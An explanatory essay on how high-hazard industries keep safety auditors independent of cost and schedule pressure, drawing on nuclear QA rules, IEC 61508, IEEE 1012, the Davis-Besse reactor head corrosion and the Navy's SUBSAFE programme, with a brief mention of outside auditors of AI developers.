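# How safety audit teams are kept independent of cost and schedule pressure, in high-hazard industries and at AI developers

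## What a safety audit is and what makes it independent

A safety audit is a systematic check, against stated criteria, of whether an organisation did its safety work as required and whether that work is effective. Nuclear power stations, aircraft makers, submarine builders, space agencies and chemical plants use them. The auditors usually work inside, or for, an organisation that loses money whenever work stops. These industries therefore have safeguards meant to keep cost and delivery dates from influencing the auditors' judgement: reporting lines that bypass the managers responsible for output, separate owners of the technical rules, power to halt work, protection from retaliation, and rules on who chooses and pays the auditor. Outside auditors of frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models that are among the most capable or close to it, now face the same problem.

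### Audits, inspections and reviews

IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), is the general international standard for electronic systems that keep dangerous equipment safe, such as a chemical plant's emergency shutdown system. *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), a guide for engineers from The 61508 Association, gives the standard's definition of an audit as a "systematic and independent examination" of whether safety procedures match the planned arrangements, are applied effectively, and suit their purpose. Under this definition, a manager's review of his own department's records is not an audit, even if it is thorough, because it is not independent.

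IEC 61508 pairs the audit with a functional safety assessment, in which assessors judge from evidence whether the system achieves the risk reduction that the plant needs. An audit in the narrow IEC sense does not make that judgement. If engineers followed every procedure but installed a shutdown system that reacts too slowly for the hazard, it would take an assessment to catch the problem. People often confuse the two, as The 61508 Association notes, partly because assessors rely on audit records and use audit techniques to find more evidence. Outside this standard, "audit" commonly covers both, and auditors and assessors face the same pressures.

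A safety audit examines the system for producing and checking work, whereas a routine inspection examines a particular piece of work. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Quality Assurance Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants and Fuel Reprocessing Plants*, usually cited as Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50, covers inspections and audits separately. Under Criterion X, someone other than the welder checks a weld against the drawings and instructions. The company may also set hold points, where work must stop until its designated representative consents. Under Criterion XVIII, auditors check whether the inspections took place, whether the inspectors were trained, and whether the programme as a whole catches defects. An auditor could find, for example, that inspectors passed every weld in a pipe using a gauge that nobody had calibrated.

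Peer reviewers are practitioners of the same trade, from another team or company, who give their opinion of a design or plant. They often work without a fixed checklist, and nobody has to act on their conclusions. Criterion III of Appendix B requires a stricter form of review, in which people other than the original designers verify a design, though the verifiers may belong to the same organisation.

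A regulator's inspector works for the state and has legal authority, so her findings can lead to penalties or the loss of a licence. She does not replace the company's own auditors. Appendix B requires the company to establish and run the quality assurance programme, and the company stays responsible for it even if contractors do the work.

In an internal audit, an organisation audits itself. In a second-party audit, a customer audits its supplier. A third-party audit is done by a body that is neither the organisation nor its customer. These labels describe only how the auditor's employer is related to the organisation being audited. A third party may depend heavily on the company it audits, and some internal auditors have considerable freedom.

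### How cost and schedule reach an auditor

A manager who wants a more lenient audit can get one through ordinary decisions about people, money and dates, without asking anyone to change a finding. Many of those decisions have legitimate reasons.

Career concerns can weaken an internal auditor's independence, because she has a boss, an annual appraisal and hopes of a next job, quite possibly in a department she audits. IEEE 1012, a standard for checking software from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, warns that peer pressure from developers may also affect how aggressively in-house checkers analyse and test the product (IEEE, 2005). The 61508 Association advises assessors that they may need "a less critical, and more understanding and helpful approach" if a team reacts defensively. This is sensible advice for getting people to cooperate, but it also shows how an audited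 team's mood can influence an assessor without anyone meaning harm.

Control of the budget is a less visible threat to independence. When developers control the money for checking, IEEE expects them to spend some of it on development problems if the project runs into trouble. A US National Academies committee that studied the Space Shuttle's software in the early 1990s reached a similar view. In *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, the committee argued that when an undiscovered error would be expensive, large software changes and critical deadlines call for more independent checking, whatever it costs. It added that deadlines and tight budgets can push managers to cut the checking instead.

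Auditors have little time, even in a well-run audit. Lundteigen's *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a university course text, describes a typical outside assessment in which one or two people prepare for a few days, then spend one or two days on the visit and interviews. They spot-check the main documents and leave the rest unread. According to The 61508 Association, operators also quite often plan a single assessment immediately before the plant starts up, although earlier ones would let engineers fix faults in the design stage. A serious finding just before startup disrupts the schedule most, because the equipment is already in place and everyone is waiting.

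The audited team can also influence an audit through its access to information. In the process that The 61508 Association suggests, the team names a "focal point", who identifies the likely sources of evidence for each checklist item and gathers them for review. This saves days of searching, but it means that someone from the audited side makes the first selection, so the assessor has to know what else to ask for. The most serious failures to comply, the Association observes, tend to be in areas that nobody addressed at all, and those areas leave few documents to gather.

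An outside firm also knows, when it drafts its report, that the client can decline to renew its contract without giving a reason.

### A finding that halts a plant

In a hypothetical example, a chemical plant earns its owner $1 million a day. An outside firm audits the plant once a year for $200,000, which covers five auditors for 20 days at $2,000 a day each. They find that a relief valve may not open at the pressure it should. The repair will halt the plant for 20 days and cost the owner $20 million in lost earnings, 100 times the audit fee.

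| Invented figure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Owner's loss from the halt (20 days at $1 million) | $20 million |
| Firm's fee this year | $200,000 |
| Fees from four further yearly contracts | $800,000 |
| Firm's chance of keeping those contracts if it stays silent | 90% |
| Firm's chance of keeping them if it reports the valve | 50% |
| Expected fees lost by reporting (40% of $800,000) | $320,000 |

The halt costs the owner 100 times the audit fee. The firm expects to lose $320,000 in future income if it reports the valve, which is more than it earned from the audit. Suppose the valve has a 1% chance of causing an accident in the coming year, and the blame would cost the firm $10 million. The expected cost of staying silent is then $100,000, so on money alone the firm does better by not reporting.

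Suppose that the accident would do $5 billion of damage, of which the owner would bear $500 million before going bankrupt, and that the repair would remove the risk. Counting everyone's losses, the $20 million halt is worthwhile if the chance of an accident exceeds 0.4% ($20 million divided by $5 billion). Counting only the owner's losses, the chance has to exceed 4%. If the chance is 1%, the halt is worth its cost to society as a whole but not to the owner. A plant manager whose bonus depends on this year's output has an even narrower interest, since the halt would certainly eliminate the bonus, while the accident will probably never happen.

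The time allowed for an audit creates a similar gap. If the plant stands idle until the audit ends, one more day of checking adds $10,000 to the auditors' bill and costs the owner $1 million in downtime. The owner therefore has much more reason to want the audit finished quickly than to worry about the auditors' daily rate.

This calculation leaves out professional pride, legal duties and the firm's reputation with other clients, which keep many auditors honest. Still, a code of ethics doesn't reduce the $320,000 figure, while having someone other than the owner award the contract removes most of it.

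### The nuclear rule

Appendix B dates from 1970, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission last amended it in March 2026. It covers quality assurance (QA), which uses checks, audits and inspections to verify that people did safety-related work correctly. Criterion I comes closest to a legal definition of an auditor's independence. It requires QA staff to report to a level of management that gives them the authority and freedom they need, "including sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations".

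Around that phrase Criterion I sets out several concrete duties:

- The company must put in writing the authority and duties of everyone whose work affects safety-related functions.
- QA staff must have enough authority and organisational freedom to identify problems, to initiate, recommend or provide solutions, and to verify that others carried the solutions out.
- Whoever is responsible for QA at a given location must have direct access to the levels of management needed for the job, whatever the organisation chart looks like.

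The Commission sets no measure for "sufficient", such as a number of management levels between the QA head and the plant manager. It accepts various structures because companies differ in size, activity and location. The reporting level is high enough if it provides the required freedom, which makes the test flexible but a little circular. A company can show a regulator its organisation chart at any time, but whether the structure provides that freedom may only become clear when a QA manager reports a finding that would be expensive to act on.

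The phrase "when opposed" is harder to interpret. It could mean that QA staff may share the plant's concern for budgets and dates until these conflict with safety, or that they must be independent of that concern at all times. The stricter reading seems better, because the duty concerns the level to which people report, and a company can hardly change its reporting lines whenever a dispute arises. The lenient reading also requires somebody to decide that a conflict exists, and Criterion I does not specify who. When a manager approves a shorter audit plan or a vacant post in the QA department, the decision looks like an ordinary saving, and the conflict with safety appears later, if at all.

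Criterion I has no rule on who sets the QA budget, who appraises or dismisses the QA head, or how bonuses work. The powers it lists range from identifying problems to verifying solutions, but do not include an express power to stop work. Nuclear companies have filled these gaps through practice and further guidance.

Criterion XVIII requires the company to run planned and periodic audits that cover all aspects of the QA programme and determine whether it is effective. The auditors must be trained, work from written procedures or checklists, and be people "not having direct responsibilities in the areas being audited". Since the audits cover the QA programme itself, QA staff cannot audit their own part of it.

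Criterion XVIII's test of independence is fairly easy to pass. An engineer from the next department qualifies even if she shares a boss with the people she audits and hopes to join them next year. The managers responsible for the audited area also review the results. This helps get problems fixed, since those managers control the repairs, but they also have the most to lose from the report. Criterion XVIII therefore keeps people from auditing their own work, but auditors' protection from pressure by their managers has to come from Criterion I.

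### Managerial, technical and financial independence

IEEE 1012 takes the idea apart in a way that Appendix B does not. It deals with verification and validation, that is, with showing that software matches its specification and that it does the job its users need. The 2004 edition contains an annex on independent verification and validation with three parameters. (The current edition, IEEE's *System, Software, and Hardware Verification and Validation* (2016), covers hardware and whole systems as well.)

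Managerial independence means that the checkers take no orders from those they check. An organisation separate from both the developers and the programme's managers is responsible for the checking. The checkers choose which parts to examine, how and when to examine them, and which problems to pursue. They report their findings to the developers and the programme managers at the same time, without needing the developers' approval first.

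Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in the development, form their own understanding of the problem, and use their own tools. If a separate simulator would cost too much, they may share the developers' simulator, but must first test it for errors that could hide errors in the product. The reasoning is that people close to a design stop seeing its subtler faults. NASA reports that its independent programme found problems in the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station well after they began operating, although the agency's best engineers had worked on both. NASA is assessing its own programme here, but its account is consistent with that reasoning.

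Financial independence means that the developers don't control the checkers' budget, so nobody can divert the money or use it to put pressure on the checkers.

IEEE then grades five common arrangements:

| Arrangement | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical: a separate organisation with all three kinds | rigorous | rigorous | rigorous |
| Modified: a separate team that reports to the main contractor | rigorous | conditional | rigorous |
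| Integrated: a separate organisation working beside the developers | conditional | rigorous | rigorous |
| Internal: other staff of the same developer | conditional | conditional | conditional |
| Embedded: the developer's own staff, inside the development effort | minimal | minimal | minimal |

The classical form is usually required where a software error could kill people. The National Academies committee gives the example of the US Navy's Trident submarine programme, in which one naval laboratory developed the software and another checked it. Both belonged to the Navy, so a single parent organisation can provide all three kinds of independence if it is large enough.

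However, Air Force representatives told the committee that the farther a checking team is from daily development, the longer its findings take to arrive. They also said that independent teams had caught errors that would otherwise have been missed. IEEE's integrated form is an attempt to get findings quickly while keeping the checkers independent. The checkers sit beside the developers, but another organisation manages and funds them. Despite their name, the embedded evaluators at AI developers are closer to this form than to IEEE's embedded form, because they come from outside the company.

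### More hazard, more distance

IEC 61508 sets how independent an assessor must be according to the size of the hazard. Engineers give each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, and a higher level means the function has to work more reliably. In *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (Sammarco and Fries, 2003), a mining version of the standard, a failure at SIL 1 might cause an injury that needs no emergency treatment, and a failure at SIL 3 a life-threatening one. The level determines who may carry out the functional safety assessment. *Functional Safety Assessments*, a page by the control-system maker Yokogawa, sets out the scale from the 2010 edition. The mining guidance follows an earlier edition with some changes.

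| Level | IEC 61508, from Yokogawa | Mining guidance, from Sammarco and Fries |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | independent person | independent person |
| SIL 2 | independent person, preferably a department | independent person and department both highly recommended |
| SIL 3 | independent department, preferably an organisation | department and third party both highly recommended; a lone person not recommended |
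| SIL 4 | independent organisation only | level not used |

Sammarco and Fries define the first of the three grades, an independent person, as someone who takes no part in the activities under assessment and has no direct responsibility for them, much as in Criterion XVIII. The second, an independent department, is separate from the departments that do the work. The top grade, which they call a third party, is separate "by management and other resources", and a division or subsidiary of the same company can qualify. IEC 61508 itself allows this, according to a note cited on a help page by Omron, a maker of automation equipment. A company with a skilled safety organisation under separate management may use it even where the standard calls for an independent organisation. A small company may have to hire outsiders even to find one independent person.

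Besides hazard, Sammarco and Fries list other factors, taken from the IEC standard, that can justify greater independence: complexity, a novel design or technology, and a lack of experience or service history with anything similar. A new technology lacks the long record that a checker can compare a familiar design with, so more depends on the checker's judgement, and bias in that judgement is harder to spot.

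The scale measures distance on the organisation chart and, at the top, separate resources. It does not measure what anyone stands to gain.

### Competence, impartiality and authority

Independence is easily confused with other qualities an auditor needs. Of these, it most often conflicts with competence, because the people who know a plant best tend to be those who built or run it. IEEE counts their knowledge as the main benefit of internal checking. An independent outsider with little experience may miss what an insider would spot at once. The 61508 Association asks for assessors who know the field well enough to see what is missing, and warns that people working beyond their experience often do not know what they lack.

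Impartiality is a state of mind, whereas independence describes a position. A QA manager whose bonus depends on output may still report every fault, even if doing so shrinks her bonus. An independent professor may have decided long ago that a technology is safe, or that it is dangerous. Rules deal with reporting lines, contracts and accounts because outsiders can check these more easily than a person's state of mind. Appearances also matter, since a report that nobody believes does little good. JDN's *Guiding Principles of IV&V*, a Malaysian government handbook that builds on IEEE 1012, requires all three kinds of independence "both in reality and perceptions".

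Authority is the power to make others act on a finding. Assessors under IEC 61508 recommend acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection, and someone else decides. A plant may therefore start up against the advice of an independent, expert auditor. Stop-work authority, the recognised right to halt an activity on safety grounds, is granted separately, and a company can give it to people with no independence, such as the crew doing the job.

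### Four cases

Four invented auditors show where the definitions agree and where they miss something.

The first is a QA head who reports to a plant manager whose pay depends on output. By IEEE's measure she lacks managerial independence, and financial independence too if the manager sets her budget, though her technical judgement may be sound. The arrangement looks unacceptable under Criterion I because her manager has a personal stake in cost and schedule. The company might answer that she also has direct access to a vice-president, but how much that helps depends largely on whether she could use it without losing her job. She would still count as independent under two other rules. She meets Criterion XVIII because she has no direct responsibility for operations, and her department is separate from the operating departments, so it could assess a SIL 3 system, the second-highest level on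 the IEC scale.

A reviewer may also have a separate boss but get its budget from the project. In a close example from the Shuttle programme, the safety, reliability and quality assurance office at NASA's Johnson Space Center reported to the director of the centre and not to the programme. But part of its money for checking software came from the Shuttle programme office, so the National Academies Press volume describes it as managerially independent and financially dependent. This arrangement can hide faults without anyone suppressing a finding, because a reviewer with less money examines less of the project. The contractors who checked the Shuttle's flight software worked within a similar limit. One of them, Intermetrics, concentrated on ascent and descent, and examined other parts of the software only after the programme had identified them as pressing. Appendix B does not clearly cover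 this problem, as Criterion I has no rule on budgets. A fixed sum that the project can neither cut nor delay would solve most of the problem.

The third is an outside firm that earns half its income from one client. It has its own managers, experts and tools, and it meets the IEC requirement for an independent organisation even at SIL 4. If the client is the company under audit, the firm fails IEEE's test of financial independence, because the client controls the money. Any other firm the client hired would also fail, and IEEE's definition does not distinguish between firms by how much they need the work. Losing the $200,000 fee from the plant example could close a firm with a yearly income of $400,000, but the fee would be only 1% of the income of a firm that earns $20 million. A rule against this kind of dependence would have to cover the auditor's accounts as well as its contract. The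 evidence on how much such dependence changes what auditors report comes mostly from industries where the audited company chooses and pays the auditor.

The last is an outside body with its own funding and management that relies wholly on data from the company. It is strong where the other three are weak, but it has little technical independence. IEEE discusses a comparable problem in an annex on reused software, where checkers often lack the original design records. One fallback is to review the developer's own quality assurance and test results. IEEE lists "Not a totally independent analysis" among the drawbacks of this approach and adds that the scope of the developer's work limits what the reviewer can find. Running the software against fresh test cases does count as independent analysis, although it can miss errors that never show in the output.

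A careful auditor who reviews only company data can still find contradictions, missing tests and conclusions that the data do not support, but not a hazard that the company never measured or a bad result that it left out. Auditors rely on the company to different degrees, and few can avoid it entirely. Even IEEE lets checkers share the developers' tools once they have tested them. Sammarco and Fries recommend that the assessor of a mining system select some of the tests and witness them. Even a few tests chosen this way would help a body that otherwise sees only what the company sends, because the company could not know in advance which results it would have to produce.

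## Nuclear auditors who report above the production line

US nuclear operators keep their auditors outside the production line, the chain of managers responsible for output, budget and delivery dates. Appendix B doesn't specify most of this arrangement, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has published what its staff will accept. For applications to build and run new reactors, the staff use *Quality Assurance Program Description* (2015), a section of the NRC's Standard Review Plan. A company may organise QA differently from this guidance if it lists each difference and shows that its approach meets the regulations. Other sections of the plan, based on older industry standards, cover other QA programmes, so the details vary from plant to plant.

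### The QA head's place in the company

Under the review plan, the QA head must rank at least as high as the highest line manager directly responsible for work that affects quality, such as engineering, purchasing or operations. The QA head therefore cannot work for the plant manager, but the two can be peers who report to the same boss, such as a site vice-president. The QA head also approves the QA manual, communicates openly with other senior managers and refers serious matters to top management. The person who runs QA at the site must have no other duties, and so is not also responsible for meeting production targets.

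The plan is weaker on resources. It requires the QA department to be large enough for its work, but the NRC applies that rule to design, site-permit and construction programmes, not to operating plants. An operator could therefore give its QA head a high rank but a very small staff. NRC inspectors might notice because, under one of their procedures, they check the QA department's structure, independence and training against what the company promised.

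### From audit plan to closed finding

For audits, operators use NQA-1, a nuclear quality assurance standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. The NRC endorses its 2017, 2019 and 2022 editions, with exceptions. EFCOG, a group of US Energy Department contractors, has compared the 2008, 2009 and 2017 texts, and all three repeat Appendix B's independence requirement almost word for word.

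Once a plant is running, the 2017 edition requires an audit of every functional area, such as maintenance or radiation protection, within two years. If an annual evaluation shows that an area is performing well, the operator can extend the interval by a year at a time, up to four years. Older guidance, which the NRC cited when reviewing one operator's programme, also set a two-year cycle but required more frequent audits of some subjects. Auditors had to check every six months how the plant corrected faults in safety-related equipment, and every 12 months whether it was keeping to its technical specifications, the operating limits in its licence.

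The auditing organisation writes a plan for each audit and picks the team before the work starts. The plan covers the scope, requirements, people, schedule and checklists. A lead auditor runs the team. To qualify, lead auditors must normally have passed an examination and taken part in at least five QA audits in the previous three years, including a nuclear one in the last year.

Suppose that the team discovers that maintenance crews keep cleaning up after the same leak without tracing its source. Under NQA-1 the finding then goes through these steps:

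1. The auditors examine enough evidence to judge whether the leak programme works. If the leak needs prompt action, they tell the managers of the audited area immediately.
2. The lead auditor signs a report and issues it to the audited organisation. It describes the scope, the people contacted, each finding and how effective the programme is.
3. The maintenance managers investigate, schedule a correction and reply in writing. For a significant fault they must also prevent a recurrence.
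4. The auditors, or someone acting for them, evaluate the reply.
5. Someone checks that the correction happened on schedule, and the plant files the plan, the report, the replies and the proof of completion.

The audited managers choose the date in step 3, and NQA-1 sets no outer limit. They could put the repair off until the next refuelling shutdown, when it would cause no extra loss of production, and the auditors would then have to decide whether that is soon enough. The review plan requires the company to have a way of resolving disputes between QA and other departments, but it does not specify who decides them. The QA head can take the matter to top management, and managers must also be told about significant faults and worsening trends. Unless QA uses a power to halt the work, the outcome depends on an executive who manages both sides.

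### The review committee

Auditors mostly check whether people followed the programme. A separate review group examines important safety decisions, including some that managers have not yet carried out. It reviews plant changes, unusual tests and proposed licence amendments, as well as violations, serious events and the corrective action that follows them. Any member of the group, the plant manager or the site vice-president can bring it a nuclear safety matter. Every two years the group also audits QA's audit programme.

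The review plan lets an operator choose between two forms of this group.

| | Independent review body | Independent review committee |
|---|---|---|
| Members | a group, or several company units together | at least five people, with only a minority from the site's operating organisation |
| Reports to | no level set | a level above the plant manager |
| Meetings | no minimum | quarterly at first, then at least twice a year |
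| Extra check | a yearly review of its results by a separate team | none set |

The committee has more distance from the plant on paper. The body has looser membership rules, which the yearly review is meant to offset. The reviewers must be independent of cost and schedule and of the departments concerned, but plant and corporate managers decide when the review takes place, what it covers and who is on the team. A manager who doesn't want to discuss a recurring leak could leave it out of the scope without overruling anyone.

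### British and international versions

Licence Condition 13, a standard condition of UK nuclear site licences, requires operators to set up a similar body, a nuclear safety committee, and seek its advice on safety matters. The committee cannot overrule the operator, but an operator that intends to reject its advice must notify the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the British regulator, and give reasons. This makes it harder to set aside unwelcome advice quietly. The NRC's review plan contains no equivalent duty for either of the American forms.

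Many British operators also employ an internal regulator, a team of inspectors who work outside the production line. They assess safety proposals and inspect the site much as the state's inspectors do. They have better access than an outsider and can usually raise concerns with the board, but the company still pays them and decides how many to hire.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's GSR Part 2 (2016), a set of safety requirements that countries can write into their own rules, requires independent assessors to have enough authority for the job and direct access to senior management. It also bars them from assessing areas that their own line managers run. This prevents an engineer from auditing another team under the same boss, an arrangement that Criterion XVIII allows. The rule can't separate auditors from everyone they audit, though, because everyone in a company ultimately reports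 to the same chief executive.

### The hole in the Davis-Besse reactor head

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, operated by FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, had QA audits and a company review board, but it came close to a serious accident in 2002.

The cooling water in this type of reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. The reactor vessel has a steel lid, called the head, and the control-rod mechanisms pass through it in metal nozzles. At Davis-Besse, some nozzles cracked and leaked, leaving boric acid on the head that slowly corroded the steel.

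Workers repairing a nozzle found the damage by chance on 5 March 2002. The cavity covered about 20 to 30 square inches and went through the full 6.63 inches of carbon steel, according to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary from the US Energy Department. Only the stainless steel lining still held the reactor's pressure, and it was about three-eighths of an inch thick and designed to resist corrosion, not to carry the load. The NRC concluded that if the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost coolant and the plant would have had to rely on its emergency systems. The audit office of the US Congress (GAO, 2004) ranked the event as the industry's most serious safety issue since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

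The plant could have inspected its nozzles sooner. In August 2001, after other reactors had reported cracked nozzles, the NRC issued a bulletin on nozzle inspections and wanted the most susceptible plants to inspect by the end of the year. FirstEnergy preferred to wait for a refuelling shutdown planned for the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, but then accepted a shutdown on 16 February, 47 days after the deadline. The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the NRC had allowed the delay largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown. Schedule pressure had therefore affected the regulator as well as the company. The NRC's *News and Correspondence for 2002* lists the staff's written evaluation of the plant's response to the bulletin under 3 December, nine months after workers had found the hole.

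FirstEnergy had also withheld information from the government. The Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy acted appropriately over Davis-Besse event, NRC says* (2010) reports that this led to a record $34 million in fines and the conviction of two former employees.

### What the auditors had reported

On 15 August 2002, FirstEnergy's managers met the NRC panel overseeing the plant. Their answers, transcribed in NRC (2002), were unusually frank about how the checkers had performed.

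Lew Myers, the chief operating officer, had reviewed the QA department's documents. He said QA had warned in 1999 that the plant investigated the causes of faults poorly, that the same problems kept coming back and that nobody was tracking the trends. "As a senior team we didn't do much with that," Myers told the panel. The weakness QA described later let the corrosion spread.

In 2000, QA reported that workers had cleaned the head thoroughly. Myers thought the QA person had obviously never gone down to look at it. GAO's report on the event includes a picture of rust and boric acid on the head, which the NRC's resident inspector had seen during that year's refuelling shutdown. The picture shows that an auditor had something to follow up, though it doesn't prove on its own that the head was still dirty when the plant restarted.

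The plant had also once had an independent safety engineering group, but it no longer existed by 2002. Shortly before the plant's twelfth refuelling shutdown, in 2000, managers wanted to delay a modification to the structure above the head until the fourteenth. The work would have made the head easier to inspect and clean. Mario DeStefano, a member of the company's investigation team, said that the group had seemed uneasy. Its members asked whether the work could be done in the twelfth or thirteenth shutdown, but eventually agreed to the delay. Workers found the cavity during the thirteenth. Jack Grobe, who chaired the NRC panel, remarked that even this group had focused on production. DeStefano agreed that this was true in the one instance his team had seen, and added that the group did not appear often in the documents.

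The company's nuclear review board met routinely, but as a courtesy to busy staff it typically did not meet at the plant during refuelling shutdowns, when it could have watched workers inspect the head for boric acid. Myers said the company was considering bringing members in during shutdowns, and he doubted that many other operators did so.

### Reporting lines and technical doubt

The QA warning of 1999 reached senior management, so the reporting line worked, but the managers failed to act. The company's own slides, *Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station*, attribute the event to a focus on production that management had set, combined with doing the minimum that regulations required. Direct access to top management is a limited protection when the pressure comes from top management itself.

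The clean report of 2000 was a different kind of failure. QA had no bad news to pass on because its representative had accepted that the head was clean. Promoting the person who ran QA or giving her a line to the board would not have changed the report. Someone had to doubt the claim and inspect the head.

In the company's technical report, *Confirmatory Action Letter Response*, Bergendahl (2002) maintained that engineers had recognised the possibility of nozzle cracks but had not anticipated such serious damage to the head. An auditor who checks work against stated criteria will struggle with a hazard that the criteria leave out. That only partly excuses the failure, because it takes little foresight to investigate a visibly dirty head. In *Root Cause Analysis of the Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, the company's own engineers told the NRC that inadequate inspection of the head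 was to blame (Wood, McLaughlin and Loehlein, 2002). In a 2007 letter, the operator, FENOC, stood by its position that it could have identified the leak before the shutdown of 2000 if it had cleaned the head.

The safety engineering group falls between these two failures. Its members raised some doubt but did not press it. It is unclear from the record whether they lacked the authority to insist or had worked beside the plant's engineers for so long that a delay of several years seemed normal. Checkers' organisational distance from a plant and their willingness to doubt it probably affect each other, because checkers who depend on a plant's goodwill tend to adopt its assumptions.

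Local practice seems to have mattered a great deal. Steve Loehlein, who led the investigation team, had sat on the corrective action review board at the company's Beaver Valley plant. That board met every week and examined many minor reports. The equivalent board at Davis-Besse met about once a month and looked mainly at major reports. Both boards followed the same company procedure, which Loehlein thought had allowed too much flexibility.

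Myers and his colleagues had a reason to blame past management and to present the problems as curable, because they needed the NRC's permission to restart the plant. Even so, their account of the failures agrees with what outsiders concluded. An NRC task force that examined the agency's own regulation of reactor heads found that the plant had failed to ensure that safety issues received proper attention, and that the NRC had failed to put together information it already had. Ideastream Public Media (2002) reported that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, also warned other operators that putting production ahead of safety might be a wider problem.

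### The executive who answers for both

One argument for keeping auditors inside the company is that the operator remains responsible no matter who does the QA work. If outsiders did all the checking, plant managers might treat safety as the outsiders' concern. Internal auditors are also on site all year and know which pumps have a history of problems and which procedures people skip. In 1999, Davis-Besse's own QA staff identified the plant's central weakness, three years before anyone found the hole in the reactor vessel head.

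However, the executive to whom the QA head ultimately reports also answers to the owners for electricity sales. The *Quality Assurance Program Description*, a model programme from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, has the president and chief executive sign the QA policy. The signature gives the policy weight within the company, but it comes from the person whose results suffer most in a long shutdown. Pay can make the conflict worse. At the August meeting, Grobe told FirstEnergy that he was "very concerned" about its incentive programme.

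Executives have good reason to avoid a disaster, but the Davis-Besse managers who put production first did not know that they were choosing a shutdown of about two years. As in the relief-valve example, they saw a certain cost now and an unlikely one later. Looking under the boric acid in the 1990s would have been far cheaper than what followed. According to the NRC's *EA-05-071*, the agency confirmed only on 8 March 2004 that the company had met the conditions for restarting. The NRC's *Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident* records that the agency also fined FirstEnergy more than $5 million.

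FirstEnergy's own remedy left the conflict in place. The company added a layer of corporate managers above the plants and created a restart panel made up largely of outside industry experts, with a member from the local community. Myers promised not to recommend a restart until the panel was comfortable, but the panel reported to him and two other executives, and the company could have broken the promise. The NRC prevented an early restart by requiring the plant to stay shut.

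Letting auditors report to directors who do not run the business would reduce the conflict, though directors also represent the owners. The British duty to notify the regulator seems a stronger safeguard, because it works even when the whole company agrees on the wrong answer. It still depends on an adviser noticing the problem and objecting. At Davis-Besse, the safety engineering group withdrew its objection, so there would have been no rejected advice to report.

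### The requirement in 2026

The independence requirement in Criterion I of Appendix B, the main US rule, survived the amendment of March 2026.

The requirements are less certain under Part 53, the NRC's newer licensing framework for commercial reactors. *Part 53 Framework B Preliminary Proposed Rule Language* (2022), an early draft of one half of the framework, gave quality assurance its own subpart, with the same 18 subjects as Appendix B in the same order, from organisation to audits. It would also have required builders and manufacturers to report any significant breakdown in their QA programme that could have produced a defect, even if no defect resulted. This suggests that the NRC staff meant to carry the old system over. But the staff warned that the draft did not represent official positions and that they expected to change it, so it does not show how independent a QA head must be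 under the final rule.

More changes may follow, because an executive order of May 2025 directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale by November 2026.

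## Separating technical rules from project managers in submarines and spaceflight

At Davis-Besse, the auditors could report a fault to senior managers, but those managers decided what to do about it. The US Navy and NASA have tried to take decisions about technical requirements away from project managers. A technical authority, a person or office outside the project, owns the requirements and alone may waive them. The project manager remains responsible for the budget and delivery date, and has to meet those requirements.

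A waiver is formal permission to depart from a requirement, for example to install a pipe whose wall is slightly thinner than specified. Many waivers are harmless, and large projects could hardly run without them. But a manager who can grant waivers can use them to avoid almost any delay. This power can also undermine an audit without anyone pressuring the auditors. If the manager waives the thickness requirement before the auditors measure the pipe, they will find no violation.

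### The loss of USS Thresher

The Navy's arrangement goes back to the nuclear submarine USS Thresher, which sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963 with 129 people aboard. Nobody knows exactly what happened. In 2003, Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan of the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which oversees the design, construction and repair of the Navy's ships, gave the House Committee on Science the Navy's best reconstruction (*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, 2003). A pipe joint probably failed and flooded the engine room, and salt water then short-circuited electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor. The crew tried to blow water out of the ballast tanks to rise, but ice had probably blocked the air pipes.

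Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During her last stay in the shipyard, workers inspected 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on what Sullivan called a "not-to-delay vessel basis", meaning that they could continue only if the inspections held nothing up. About 20 of those joints, or 14 per cent, were substandard. At the same rate, more than 400 joints across the submarine would have been substandard, and the yard would have had to inspect about 2,850 more joints to find the rest.

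The Navy set up its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, within two months.

### Three offices with separate powers

SUBSAFE covers only keeping water out of the submarine and getting the submarine back to the surface if water comes in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. For each submarine, the Navy draws a boundary around the structures and systems that matter to those two goals, and SUBSAFE's requirements apply inside it. This narrow scope probably makes it easier for project managers to accept non-negotiable rules, since the rules cover only part of the submarine.

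At headquarters, the Navy divides the work among three offices.

| Office | What it controls | What it does not control |
|---|---|---|
| Programme manager | cost, schedule and performance of the submarine | the technical requirements |
| Technical authority | technical standards, and any waiver of them | the submarine's budget and delivery date |
| Submarine Safety and Quality Assurance Office | SUBSAFE policy and audits | the technical standards, and the submarine's budget and delivery date |

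NAVSEA gives named experts a warrant, which is formal authority over a defined technical subject. If work falls short of a standard, the warrant holder identifies the risks and decides whether they are acceptable. The holder must discuss the matter fully and coordinate the decision with the programme manager and the safety office, but the technical side makes the final decision on SUBSAFE's requirements. The systems engineer Nancy Leveson writes in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that programme managers may choose only among options that the technical authority has found acceptable. For example, a manager can pick the cheaper of two approved valves but cannot approve a third.

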